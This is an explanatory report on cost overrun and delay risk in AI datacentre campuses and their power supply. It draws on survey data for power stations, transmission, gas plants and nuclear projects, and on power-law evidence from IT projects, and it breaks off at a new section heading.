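# Cost overrun risk in AI datacentre and energy projects, and its economic consequences

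## What is being built, and how an overrun is measured

AI companies train and run their models in datacentres, large buildings full of computer chips. A group of these buildings on one site is called a campus. Companies usually announce a campus with a price, an opening date and a size, given as the electrical power it will draw in gigawatts (GW). Regulators, lenders, reporters and others who have to judge such an announcement need to work out whether the campus will cost what the company said, open on time and earn enough to repay the investment, and who will pay if it doesn't.

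### What the money buys

Chips account for most of the cost. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) priced a campus that draws 200 megawatts (MW) in *Financing the AI Buildout*. About 167 MW of that reaches the computers, and the rest goes mainly to cooling. The campus has room for roughly 1,170 racks, cabinets that each hold 72 of Nvidia's graphics processors and draw about 142 kilowatts. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw five to ten kilowatts. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so the builders pipe liquid directly to the chips. The buildings also need transformers, switchgear, batteries and backup generators, and the site needs substations and a high-voltage line outside its boundary. Some developers add on-site generation, a power plant beside the datacentre that supplies it directly. At full load, the campus would use as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American homes.

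Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt datacentre at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. The $8.2 billion consists of $5.6 billion (68%) for computing equipment, $2.2 billion (27%) for the buildings with their cooling and electrical systems, and $0.4 billion (5%) for the power connection. In October 2026, BofA Global Research estimated $49 billion per gigawatt, with 78% for computing equipment, as Collins (2026) reported in *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028*. That estimate included $31.4 billion for servers and $4.8 billion for networking. For neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, BofA's figure was $57 billion. The lowest estimate is from Bloomberg Intelligence, which thinks a gigawatt in Abilene, Texas, could cost more than $30 billion, according to Sina's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本*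 (2026). A fair working figure for a fully equipped gigawatt in 2026 is between $40 billion and $50 billion.

The investment firm Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of total spending, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers, 4% for backup power supplies and 4% for cooling. These are small shares, but a campus cannot open if any one of them is missing.

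Estimates differ partly because "gigawatt" can mean either the power that reaches the servers or the power that the whole site draws. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power. Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion is per gigawatt of site power, and the same campus costs about $49 billion per gigawatt of server power. Comparing a budget in one unit with a benchmark in the other can therefore produce an apparent overrun of 20% or more.

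The headline price may also leave out the chips. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana was a project of about 2 GW and $30 billion when Meta financed it in October 2025. At the draft's unit prices, buildings and power connections for 2 GW would cost $26 billion and a fully equipped campus would cost $82 billion, so the $30 billion is very unlikely to have included the servers.

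### Who is involved

AI labs, such as OpenAI, train models and need computing capacity. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They use their datacentres themselves and also rent capacity to others, including the labs. Neoclouds do similar business on a smaller scale and usually depend heavily on debt. In March 2026 Van Nieuwerburgh observed that OpenAI and many firms like it had no public credit rating and could not have financed large projects alone, so in practice they relied on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness.

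Developers find the land, secure permits and power, construct the buildings and lease them, often to a single tenant. Their lenders include banks, bondholders and private credit, meaning investment funds and insurers that lend outside banks and public bond markets. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks that debt often covers 70 to 80% of the value of buildings and power infrastructure, whereas hyperscalers pay for much of the computing equipment with their own money. The utility connects the site to the grid. It may have to build lines, substations or power stations for one customer, and it normally recovers the cost through electricity bills.

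At Hyperion, Meta is the sole tenant, the investment firm Blue Owl bought 80% of the equity, and outside lenders supplied $27 billion. On the same campus, an overrun on a substation can therefore hurt different parties from an overrun on servers.

### How much companies are spending

Four hyperscalers expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their October guidance: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. These figures cover the companies' whole capital budgets, not only datacentres. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. With Oracle added, Van Nieuwerburgh expects the 2026 total to pass $800 billion, up from $97 billion in 2020, and to exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time, which makes outside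 lenders much more important than before. BofA puts worldwide datacentre spending at $1 trillion for the year.

Van Nieuwerburgh's long-range estimate is larger still. In the September 2026 draft, the United States completes 183 GW by 2032, and investment from 2025 through 2032 totals $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. That period is eight calendar years, though some accounts give seven. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 GW would cost about $7.5 trillion. Most of the rest is presumably early spending on another 118 GW that would open after 2032. The March draft puts average investment in earlier buildouts at 2.4% of GDP for railroads (1865 to 1890), 1.6% for interstate highways (1956 to 1973) and 0.8% for telecoms (1996 to 2003).

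The $10.3 trillion estimate is best read as the cost of building what companies have planned, and the actual total will depend on how much of that gets built. The March draft multiplied 200 GW by the same unit cost to get $8.2 trillion. A Columbia model that allows for cancelled and downsized projects has a central case of nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). AI datacentres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Spending in later years would have to be well above 3.6% of GDP for the eight-year average to reach that level.

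### Measuring an overrun

A cost overrun is the gap between what a project cost and what its sponsor, the company behind it, estimated, as a share of the estimate:

Cost overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost

The estimated and actual costs should both be in constant prices, meaning with inflation taken out. The estimate should be the one in force at the decision to build, called the baseline. A campus with a baseline of $10 billion and an actual cost of $12 billion has an overrun of 20%.

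The result depends heavily on those conditions. Suppose a company announces a campus at $8 billion, decides to build it at $10 billion, and raises the money a few months later on a budget of $11 billion, with all three estimates in the prices of the decision year. During construction it adds an unplanned hall for $1 billion. The final bills total $13.2 billion, but prices have risen 10% since the decision, so the cost in decision-year prices is $12 billion.

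| How the overrun is calculated | Estimate | Actual | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first announcement | $8.0bn | $12.0bn | 50% |
| Against the decision to build, inflation left in | $10.0bn | $13.2bn | 32% |
| Against the decision to build | $10.0bn | $12.0bn | 20% |
| Against the decision to build, without the added hall | $10.0bn | $11.0bn | 10% |
| Against the financing budget | $11.0bn | $12.0bn | 9% |

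A critic of the project could truthfully say 50%, and its sponsor could truthfully say 9%.

The best baseline for measuring an overrun is the budget at the decision to build, because the project was approved on that figure and the sponsor could not withdraw cheaply afterwards. The first announced figure is often a round number, given before the project's size is settled. A financing budget already includes early cost increases and usually a reserve for later ones, though a lender may still want to track it because the loan depends on it. Datacentre companies do not always publish the date of the decision, and many campuses grow in phases. In those cases, the budget in force when main construction starts on each phase is a reasonable substitute.

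Adjusting costs with a general price index removes economy-wide inflation from the measured overrun. It leaves in any additional rise in transformer prices or electricians' wages, which belongs there because the owner had to pay it and a good estimate would have allowed for it.

Scope, or what the project is supposed to deliver, causes the most argument. Extra cost is an overrun if the sponsor has to add something to deliver what it promised, but not if it chooses to build more than it planned. A gas plant that a developer buys because the grid connection is late therefore belongs in the overrun. This can matter a good deal for AI campuses, since benchmarks often leave such plant out. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, for example, models a campus that takes all its power from the grid. Scope can also shrink. A company that spends its full $10 billion budget but delivers 200 MW instead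 of the promised 250 MW has no overrun on paper, yet each megawatt has cost 25% more than planned.

Overruns are harder to measure for an AI datacentre than for a bridge because the chips installed may be newer than the ones budgeted for. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus would hold about 5,850 racks per gigawatt at about $4 million each, or $23 billion. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems to need up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each, or $32 billion. A company that budgeted for the older racks and installed the newer ones would spend about $9 billion more per gigawatt and get far more computing. It therefore makes sense to report the buildings and power separately from the computing equipment, and to judge the equipment by its cost per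 unit of computing.

The same caution applies to company totals. The four hyperscalers' spending guidance for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October. That rise reflects both additional capacity and higher prices, so it is not evidence of overruns.

### Delay and benefit shortfall

Delay is measured in the same way as cost overrun, as actual duration minus planned duration, divided by planned duration, with both counted from the decision to build. A campus that was planned to take 24 months but took 30 is 25% late. The opening date also needs a definition. Epoch AI expects Hyperion's first phase to start running around January 2028, while the leases that Van Nieuwerburgh describes begin in 2029, so whether the campus is on time depends on which date is used.

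Delay can look like a saving. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion in October, and Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries of capacity from third parties. But delay costs money because equipment ages while it sits unused. Epoch AI estimates that a campus with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, most of it the cost of capital and wear on things already bought. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion under the model's assumptions, so leaving a finished campus idle saves its owner very little. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the yearly cost would rise to about $13 billion.

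A benefit shortfall is the percentage by which a project's actual use or revenue falls below its forecast. A campus forecast to earn $3 billion a year that earns $2.4 billion has a shortfall of 20%. Shortfalls compound with cost overruns. If the same campus also cost 20% more than planned, each dollar invested brings in a third less revenue than forecast.

### Why budgets turn out too low

Researchers who study large projects usually offer three explanations for cost overruns. One is honest error, such as when the ground is softer than the survey suggested or the price of copper goes up. Another is optimism bias. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called one form of it the planning fallacy, the habit of predicting from the details of one's own plan while neglecting how similar plans turned out. The third is strategic misrepresentation, which means that someone set the budget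 low to win approval.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a leading scholar of large projects, has argued from transport projects that honest error alone cannot explain the record of overruns, because estimates are too low more often than too high and do not improve with experience. The argument is strong, but honest errors can still produce overruns on average when the cheapest of several bids wins, because the winner is more likely than the others to have guessed too low. A record of overruns also cannot separate optimism from misrepresentation, since both make estimates too low and differ only in what the estimator privately believed.

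The distinction matters because each cause has a different remedy. A reserve covers honest error. The usual remedy for optimism is reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's cost from the results of similar completed projects. Neither helps much when a sponsor deliberately understates the cost. The remedy in that case is to make whoever produced the estimate pay part of the overrun.

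A cost estimate for an AI campus may be too low or too high, depending on who benefits from it. A developer competing for a tenant, or a utility asking a regulator to approve a power station, has a reason to underestimate. A hyperscaler spending its own cash has less reason to, and may prefer a large figure that impresses investors, suppliers and politicians. An inflated announcement makes a later overrun look smaller or disappear, which is another reason to measure overruns from the estimate made at the decision to build.

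## How power stations and transmission lines have performed against their budgets

AI campuses need power, and there is a long record of budgets and final costs for power stations and transmission lines. Much of what researchers know about that record comes from two teams. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher now at Boston University, led the 2014 and 2025 surveys of energy projects. Flyvbjerg's group keeps a much larger database that covers power projects, roads, tunnels and Olympic Games.

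### What the surveys found

A 2014 survey covers 401 projects in 57 countries, the oldest from 1936. It includes nuclear reactors, hydroelectric dams, wind and solar farms, high-voltage lines and thermal plants, which burn coal, gas, oil or biomass. Together they cost about $820 billion. The mean overrun was 66.3%, or $968 million per project (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*). Three in four projects went over budget, and only 39 met their budgets exactly (Sovacool, Nugent and Gilbert, *Construction cost overruns and electricity infrastructure*).

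The second survey, Sovacool and Hanee Ryu's *Beyond economies of scale* (2025), covers 662 projects in 83 countries up to 2024, and adds geothermal plants, hydrogen plants and carbon capture. More than three in five projects went over budget. According to Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*, the projects cost $1.358 trillion in total, about two-thirds more than their combined budgets of $812 billion.

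The study's headline figure of 40% refers to cost. Hurley, writing for Sovacool's institute, says that the average project costs 40% more than expected and takes almost two years longer, and Power Magazine gives the average cost increase as 40.6%. pv magazine mistakenly reported that projects take 40% longer than planned. The average project's percentage overrun was smaller than the overrun on total spending because big projects had larger percentage overruns than small ones.

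*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) ranks 23 project types by mean overrun, using data from 11,011 projects. It measures overruns from the final investment decision and in constant prices, as section 1 recommends, so its figures are the best starting point for an assessor. It includes only projects with reliable written records. Organisations that keep good records probably also manage projects better than most, so the true average overruns may be higher.

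The table compares the three sources. The 2014 figures come from *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues. The paper's text gives no average for transmission.

| Type of project | Mean overrun, 2014 survey | Mean overrun, 2025 survey | Mean overrun, Flyvbjerg's database | Share more than 50% over, Flyvbjerg's database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
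| Nuclear power | 117% | 102.5% | 120% | 55% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 71% | 36.7% | 75% | 37% |
| Fossil or thermal power | 13% | 9.7% | 18% | 15% |
| Wind power | 8% | 5.2% | 12% | 7% |
| Transmission | – | −3.6% | 8% | 4% |
| Solar power | 1% | −2.2% | 1% | 2% |

In all three sources, reactors rank highest for cost overruns, dams second and solar at or near the bottom. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Flyvbjerg's team takes some of its data from academic research and the same projects may appear in more than one dataset.

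### Why the two surveys differ

The average overrun fell from 66% in the 2014 survey to 41% in the 2025 survey, probably mainly because the mix of projects changed. Reactors made up 180 of the 401 projects in 2014 and had a mean overrun of 117%, so they account for about 53 of the 66 percentage points. The other 221 projects ran over by about 25% on average. The 2025 survey added types that ran over much less, such as hydrogen plants (6.4%), which would have reduced the reactors' effect on the average. The average for a project's type is therefore a better starting point for assessing it than the overall average.

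The averages for single technologies fell too, and a few extreme overruns strongly affect them. The median reactor in the 2014 data ran over budget by 65%, a quarter of reactors by more than 179%, and the worst by more than 1,200%. Dropping the worst reactor would lower the nuclear average by about six points. The average fell most for dams, and their size may explain part of the fall. The average dam in the 2014 survey had a capacity of 1,865 MW, according to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, and larger dams ran further over budget. A sample with more small dams would have a lower average.

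Better management probably doesn't explain the lower nuclear figure. Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar* (2025) quotes the paper's statement that cost escalation has declined since 1976 across all projects, but reports that it grew over time for nuclear and fossil plants.

Including interest can also change the figures a great deal. The 2014 survey includes it, and Gilbert and colleagues cite an estimate that interest makes up 46% of the upfront cost of an average American reactor. Interest builds up for longer when a reactor is late, so a dataset that leaves it out will show smaller nuclear overruns. A utility's budget is fairly compared with these averages only if both treat interest the same way.

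Sovacool and Ryu report that the risk of cost escalation rises markedly above 1,561 MW, about the size of the power plant that a large campus needs. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent had earlier tested for an effect of size on the 2014 data, in *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*. By Grist's account, they found that size made overruns worse only for dams, while larger thermal plants, wind farms, solar farms and lines did better than small ones. Many of the projects above 1,561 MW are presumably dams and nuclear stations, so the threshold may partly reflect the types of project built at that size. The threshold is therefore weak evidence that a 2 GW gas plant will overrun more than a 1 GW one.

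### Why repeated units stay near budget

Flyvbjerg attributes the ranking to modularity, which means building something large from many copies of a small standard unit, such as a solar panel or wind turbine. Factories make the units under controlled conditions, and crews install the same unit hundreds or thousands of times, so they can learn from early mistakes. A fault in one unit rarely stops work on the others. The units also get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, by about 20% for solar panels each time total production doubles.

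A nuclear station has few of these advantages. Its parts depend on one another, many are specific to the site, and safety rules require almost everything to be right the first time. Construction also takes much longer, which leaves more time for a supplier to fail or interest rates to rise. Flyvbjerg calls this period the "window of doom", according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*.

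Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared solar, transmission, wind and pipelines, which they call "modular natives", with the other 19 project types. The modular group had a mean overrun of 12%, compared with 54% for the rest. Both groups have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than a bell curve would suggest, but the modular group's tail is much thinner. The researchers fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a cost ratio above x is proportional to x to the power of −α, and estimated α at 2.63 for the modular group and 0.97 for the others. These estimates imply that about one in six modular projects that reach a given high multiple of their budget go on to reach twice that multiple, compared with about half in the other group.

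When α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average. The average overrun in a sample tends to rise as researchers add projects, because they eventually add one with a larger overrun than any before it. A lender who adds the average overrun to the budget of such a project may still fall far short of the final cost.

The test is less convincing than the theory. The modular group consists of the four project types with the lowest overruns, and the researchers say they saw the pattern in the ranking before they defined the group. They had engineering reasons for this grouping, but a group made up of the best performers was bound to look better than the rest. Pipelines make up 437 of the modular group's 612 projects, and IT projects make up more than half of the comparison group, so the test largely compares pipelines with IT projects. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a good measure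 of how modular a project is, and they ask others to repeat the work with better data.

Solar farms also benefited from panel prices that fell so quickly that solar projects in the 2014 survey tended to cost less when they were late. Modularity probably still reduces overruns, since the same ordering appears in Sovacool's data and the mechanism makes sense, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

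### Hinkley Point C

The nuclear station that the French utility EDF is building at Hinkley Point in south-west England is an example of a one-off plant going over budget. When EDF decided to build its two reactors in 2016, it expected them to cost £18 billion in 2015 prices and the first to be running by the end of 2025. In January 2024 it raised the estimate to £31–35 billion in the same prices and delayed the first reactor's start to between 2029 and 2031. That is a cost overrun of 72% to 94%, a little below the average for reactors.

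Critics quote much larger increases. Gunter (2026), in *Cost creep or cost leap?*, lists estimates for Hinkley Point C that rise from $19 billion through $26 billion, $35 billion and $40 billion to $59 billion, about triple the first figure. Gunter is an anti-nuclear campaigner and doesn't give the price year of these figures. The series probably begins with an estimate from before the decision to build and ends with one that includes inflation. The length of the delay also depends on the starting point. In 2007 the head of EDF's British business said the company would switch on its first nuclear plant in Britain before Christmas 2017. According to Watts (2026), in *Hinkley Point C Is Late*, builders didn't pour the first concrete until 2017.

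EDF put much of the increase down to changes that British regulation required. It counted about 7,000, which added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete to the French design. Extra material takes longer to install, which adds to wages and interest. Fitting the pipes, cables and electrical equipment also took longer than planned. Britain had not finished a nuclear station since 1995, so contractors had to train workers and find suppliers almost from scratch. EDF could arguably have foreseen much of this, because the regulator had accepted the adapted design in 2012, four years before the decision to build.

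The British government hopes to avoid a repeat at Sizewell C, on the east coast, by copying Hinkley's design and applying its lessons. The UK parliament's Public Accounts Committee is sceptical. Its report *Sizewell C* (2026) puts the estimated cost at £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion and notes that other stations with the same reactor design have been up to 14 years late. No comparable nuclear station anywhere has come in on time and on budget, according to the report. The 2014 survey found that later reactors overran slightly more than earlier ones, though copying a design ought to help.

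### Gas plants in 2025 and 2026

Many AI campuses will depend on gas, either through the grid or from on-site plants. Thermal plants have historically run 10% to 18% over budget on average, which suggests a fairly low risk of overruns for gas. However, those figures combine coal, oil and gas plants from several decades, and the market for gas plants has changed sharply since 2023.

BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that combined-cycle gas plants, the more efficient kind, cost an average of $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, up from less than $1,500 in 2023 (EnergyNow, 2026). Marshall (2026), in *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*, gives the increase as 66% and adds that the time needed to bring a plant online grew by 23%. An analysis by the non-profit GridLab and two partners gives a similar figure of about $2,000 per kilowatt for recent projects, compared with $1,116 to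 $1,427 for plants due to open in 2026 and 2027, according to the American Public Power Association.

Turbines are the best-known cause of the rising cost of gas plants. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, 195% above the 2019 price, according to E&E News' *Gas turbine costs to spike 195% from data center boom, report says*. That is a rise of about $400 per kilowatt over eight years. BloombergNEF's figures imply that the cost of whole plants rose by about $860 per kilowatt in two years, so more than half of that increase must come from other costs. Latitude Media's *Gas turbine prices are up and aren't going down anytime soon* points to a shortage of engineering and construction firms, and to higher prices for nearly every component, from transformers to steel pipe.

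Gas turbine manufacturers have more orders than they can fill quickly. S&P Global reports that customers ordered 51 GW in 2025 and 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, while annual orders in the years up to 2023 ranged from almost nothing to 11 GW. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Siemens had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more, according to an August report (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). In October GE Vernova's chief executive told investors that orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). Prices may therefore be close to a peak, but developers who have already signed contracts will not benefit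 if they fall.

Rising market prices cause an overrun when a company sets its budget before fixing the prices of the turbine and construction. A plant budgeted at 2023 prices and bought at 2025 prices would be 66% over budget even if construction went to plan. The old average overrun of 10% to 18% is still a reasonable guide once a developer has signed firm contracts for the turbine and construction, but it is far too low without them.

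Cost estimates have risen sharply for two American gas plants. In Kentucky, two utilities owned by PPL raised the estimate for a 645 MW unit by 19%, to $1.68 billion, or about $2,600 per kilowatt. They blamed a volatile market and competition for equipment and contractors (Howland, 2026, *PPL utilities disclose 19% cost increase for Kentucky gas-fired power project*). The unit isn't finished, so the final cost could be higher. In South Carolina, regulators approved a 1,020 MW plant at Canadys in February 2024 with an estimated cost of $2.5 billion, which had doubled by November 2025 (Marcellus Drilling News, 2025, *Dominion's SC Canadys Gas-Fired Power Plant Doubles in Price*). At the approved size, $5 billion would be $4,900 per kilowatt, more than twice BloombergNEF's average. This suggests that the plant's planned size also grew, which an assessor should check before calling the whole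 increase an overrun.

The quoted price of a gas plant may also leave out the pipelines, fuel and gas storage it needs to run. Craighill (2026), in *Why the true cost of new gas plants is much higher*, argues that these can add about 30% to a project's total cost and that regulators often fail to consider them. Craighill works for GridLab and was writing an opinion article, but the omission is easy to check for, because a developer building on-site generation should be able to say who is paying for the pipeline.

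Delay usually costs a campus far more than an overrun on its gas plant. At $2,157 per kilowatt, a gigawatt of gas plant costs about $2.2 billion, and a 19% overrun adds about $410 million. Epoch AI estimates that a campus with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, so the overrun equals about two and a half weeks of the campus's costs. This helps explain why some technology companies are willing to pay well above the usual price for power that arrives early.

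### Fuel cells, batteries and new reactors

Some developers are turning to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, as at Project Jupiter in New Mexico. Others are adding large batteries. The surveys and Flyvbjerg's ranking have no category for either technology, and the 6.4% hydrogen figure is for plants that produce hydrogen, not for fuel cells. Factories make both fuel cells and batteries as small identical units, so the modularity argument suggests that installing them should cost roughly what was budgeted. That is a guess based on solar and wind, and it covers only the units. The site still needs foundations, transformers and either a gas supply or a grid connection, and any of these can be late.

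New reactors carry the heaviest risk. The most recent large reactors in the United States, two Westinghouse AP1000 units at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, or $15,000 per kilowatt. According to Power Magazine, a 2024 analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology projects that the next two could cost $8,300 to $10,375 per kilowatt, and that later ones could fall to about $4,600. This is plausible because the design is now complete and suppliers and workers have experience. But the projection assumes learning that the 2014 survey did not find in nuclear power. With Flyvbjerg's average overrun of 120%, a reactor budgeted at $9,000 per kilowatt would cost almost $20,000 per kilowatt.

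Small modular reactors, which several start-ups want to make in factories, might eventually have cost overruns more like those of wind turbines. But Flyvbjerg told Inside Climate News in 2023 that it was "completely unclear" whether they would work out. The first units will be new designs from new factories, so until companies have built several of the same kind, the record of large reactors is the safer guide. Data on first-of-a-kind plants are also scarce. Nuclear reference classes published by Britain's National Infrastructure Commission base their schedule figures for such plants on only five observations.

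### What the transmission figures leave out

Transmission lines appear to be among the safest things to build, with average results between 3.6% under budget and 8% over. However, Flyvbjerg's figure is based on only 50 projects and starts at the final investment decision. It leaves out the years that choosing a route, getting permits and fighting lawsuits may take before then, all of which are a delay for a developer waiting for the line.

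Overrun figures also leave out unfinished projects, because calculating an overrun requires a final cost. In the United States, companies completed only 322 miles of transmission lines of 345 kilovolts or more in 2024, against a Department of Energy target of 5,000 miles a year. Part of that shortfall is presumably lines that developers proposed and then delayed or abandoned.

Surveys of cost overruns also omit cancelled power stations, although there is better data on cancellations in this sector. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, found that developers cancelled 2.9% of planned fossil capacity and 4.7% of planned clean capacity in 2025. If the clean rate held for four years, about 17% of planned clean capacity would be cancelled and missing from those surveys.

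Solar and wind projects in the United States now wait five years or more for a grid connection, up from two years in 2008. Lawsuits follow about a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that complete a federal environmental review. Government agencies win 80% of these cases, but the lawsuits still add 4.2 years on average. These figures are for power plants, and a long transmission line that crosses many owners' land probably faces at least as much opposition.

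For a campus that needs a new high-voltage line, a cost overrun on the line itself is a minor worry. It is much more serious if the line opens years after the buildings, or never opens, and the developer has to buy gas turbines at short notice at whatever price they then sell for.

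## How large IT systems have performed against their budgets

An AI campus is a large computer system as well as a set of buildings that need power, so the record of IT projects may also be relevant to its budget. Most IT projects finish on or under budget, but a few cost many times their budgets and raise the average far above the typical result.

### The largest study

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total, in 2015 prices. They asked 367 organisations to share their files, and the 29 that agreed supplied about half of the records. The rest came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The baseline was the estimate in the final business case, which is close to the baseline section 1 recommends.

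The researchers had cost overrun data for 4,677 of the projects. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project's cost matched its estimate. Of these projects, 1,870 (40%) went over budget, and 495 (10.6%) cost more than twice their estimates. The 2022 paper puts 26.5% of observations in the tail. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that this figure is the 495 projects as a share of those that went over budget.

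Earlier samples from the same group had a similar shape. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects, but one project in six ran over by 200% on average. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that the typical public-sector project came in on budget but 24% late, and that 18% ran over budget by more than a quarter. Slides from Simula, a Norwegian research institute, also describe a thick tail in software projects, with the largest tenth of overruns making up half of the total. A few extreme projects may be enough to shift the average a long way, which would help explain why it was 27% in one sample and 80% in another.

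### What a power law implies

The 2022 study found that large overruns follow a power law, the same kind of curve as the Pareto distribution in section 2. The fit starts at twice the budget. Applied to the whole sample, it gives this formula, in which ^ means "to the power of":

Share of projects costing more than x times budget = 10.6% × (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

About 4.3% of projects should cost more than four times their estimates, since x ÷ 2 is 2 when x is 4, and 2^−1.3 is 0.41. Each time the multiple doubles again, the share of projects above it falls to 41% of its previous value.

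The paper gives the exponent as 2.3 because its formula, 0.65 × (x ÷ 2)^−2.3, describes the density of tail projects at each value of x. For the share of tail projects above x, the exponent is one lower, at 1.3, which is the figure comparable with the exponents in section 2.

In an older survey of 89 in-house software projects, the average overrun was 10% and the standard deviation was 46%. The table compares the chances of a large overrun that a manager would estimate from these figures, assuming that overruns follow a bell curve, with the chances from the power law.

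| Project costs more than | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times budget | 1 in 39 | 1 in 9 |
| 3 times budget | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 16 |
| 5 times budget | less than 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 31 |
| 10 times budget | practically zero | 1 in 77 |

Experience may not correct the mistake, because if one project in 77 costs more than ten times its budget, about three in ten samples of 89 projects will contain no such case.

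As section 2 noted, a curve with an exponent below 1 has no finite average. The reason can be seen by grouping projects into those that cost two to four times their budgets, those that cost four to eight times, and so on. With an exponent of 1.3, each group has 41% as many projects as the one before, at twice the cost ratio, so it adds 81% as much to the average. The additions shrink and the average is finite but high. Projects that at least double their budgets would cost 8.7 times budget on average. With an exponent of 1, every group adds the same amount, and below 1 each adds more than the last, so the total grows without limit.

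The variance, which measures how widely results spread around the average, depends on squared distances. Each group therefore adds 62% more to it than the one before, and the variance is infinite for any exponent up to 2. In the 2022 sample, the two projects with the highest ratios account for about 40% of the variance. One was a small piece of workflow software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. A standard deviation from past IT projects is therefore nearly useless for setting a reserve. The worst overrun also grows with the number of projects, so a lender with a hundred projects should expect its worst to be almost six times as large as that of a lender with ten.

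### How far to trust the curve

Researchers often see power laws where there are none. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, showed that a common method, fitting a straight line to the data on a logarithmic chart, gives biased results. The 2022 study instead followed the procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. This picks the exponent that makes the data most likely, finds where the tail starts, and then estimates how often data from a true power law would fit at least as badly as the observed data. The result was 18% or 27%, depending on the test. Clauset and colleagues reject a power law at 10% or below, so by their standard the study's data do not rule one out.

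Another curve could still fit the data as well as the power law. The most obvious candidate is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the cost ratio follows a bell curve. It also allows for large overruns, but its average and variance are always finite. The power law fitted clearly better in the researchers' direct comparison, and a lognormal tail failed the test that the power law passed. However, the comparison included every project that went over budget, so modest overruns influenced the result, even though the power law fits best only above twice the budget.

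A mix of projects with stable and volatile costs can also produce a distribution of overruns that looks like a power law. To address this, the researchers split the sample by size, type, duration and source, and found no significant differences between the groups' tails. This check is reasonable, but with so few extreme projects it could miss real differences.

The least secure claim is that IT overruns have no finite average. It rests on fitting the tail from a starting point between roughly 7 and 19 times budget, which gives an exponent below 1 (below 2 in the paper's notation). Whether an average exists depends on the far end of the tail, and the exponent is back at 1 or above when the fit uses only projects beyond 19 times budget. There are probably only a few dozen of those, so the data can't settle the matter. Costs also can't grow without limit in practice, because owners cancel projects.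 The researchers left out cancelled projects and argue that including them would make the record worse. That is probably right about the number of failures, but cancelling also caps the loss.

A follow-up study, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026), compared 23 project types and found that only IT had a tail exponent of 1 or less. Percival, who writes a newsletter on government reform, gives the figure as 0.92. If that tail starts at 50% over budget, a level that 18% of IT projects exceeded, about 3% of IT projects would cost more than ten times their budgets, compared with 1.3% on the 2022 curve. An assessor can reasonably use a range of 1% to 3% for ordinary IT projects. Any uplift that section 5 takes from these data will depend heavily on which figure in that range is used.

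### Faults that spread

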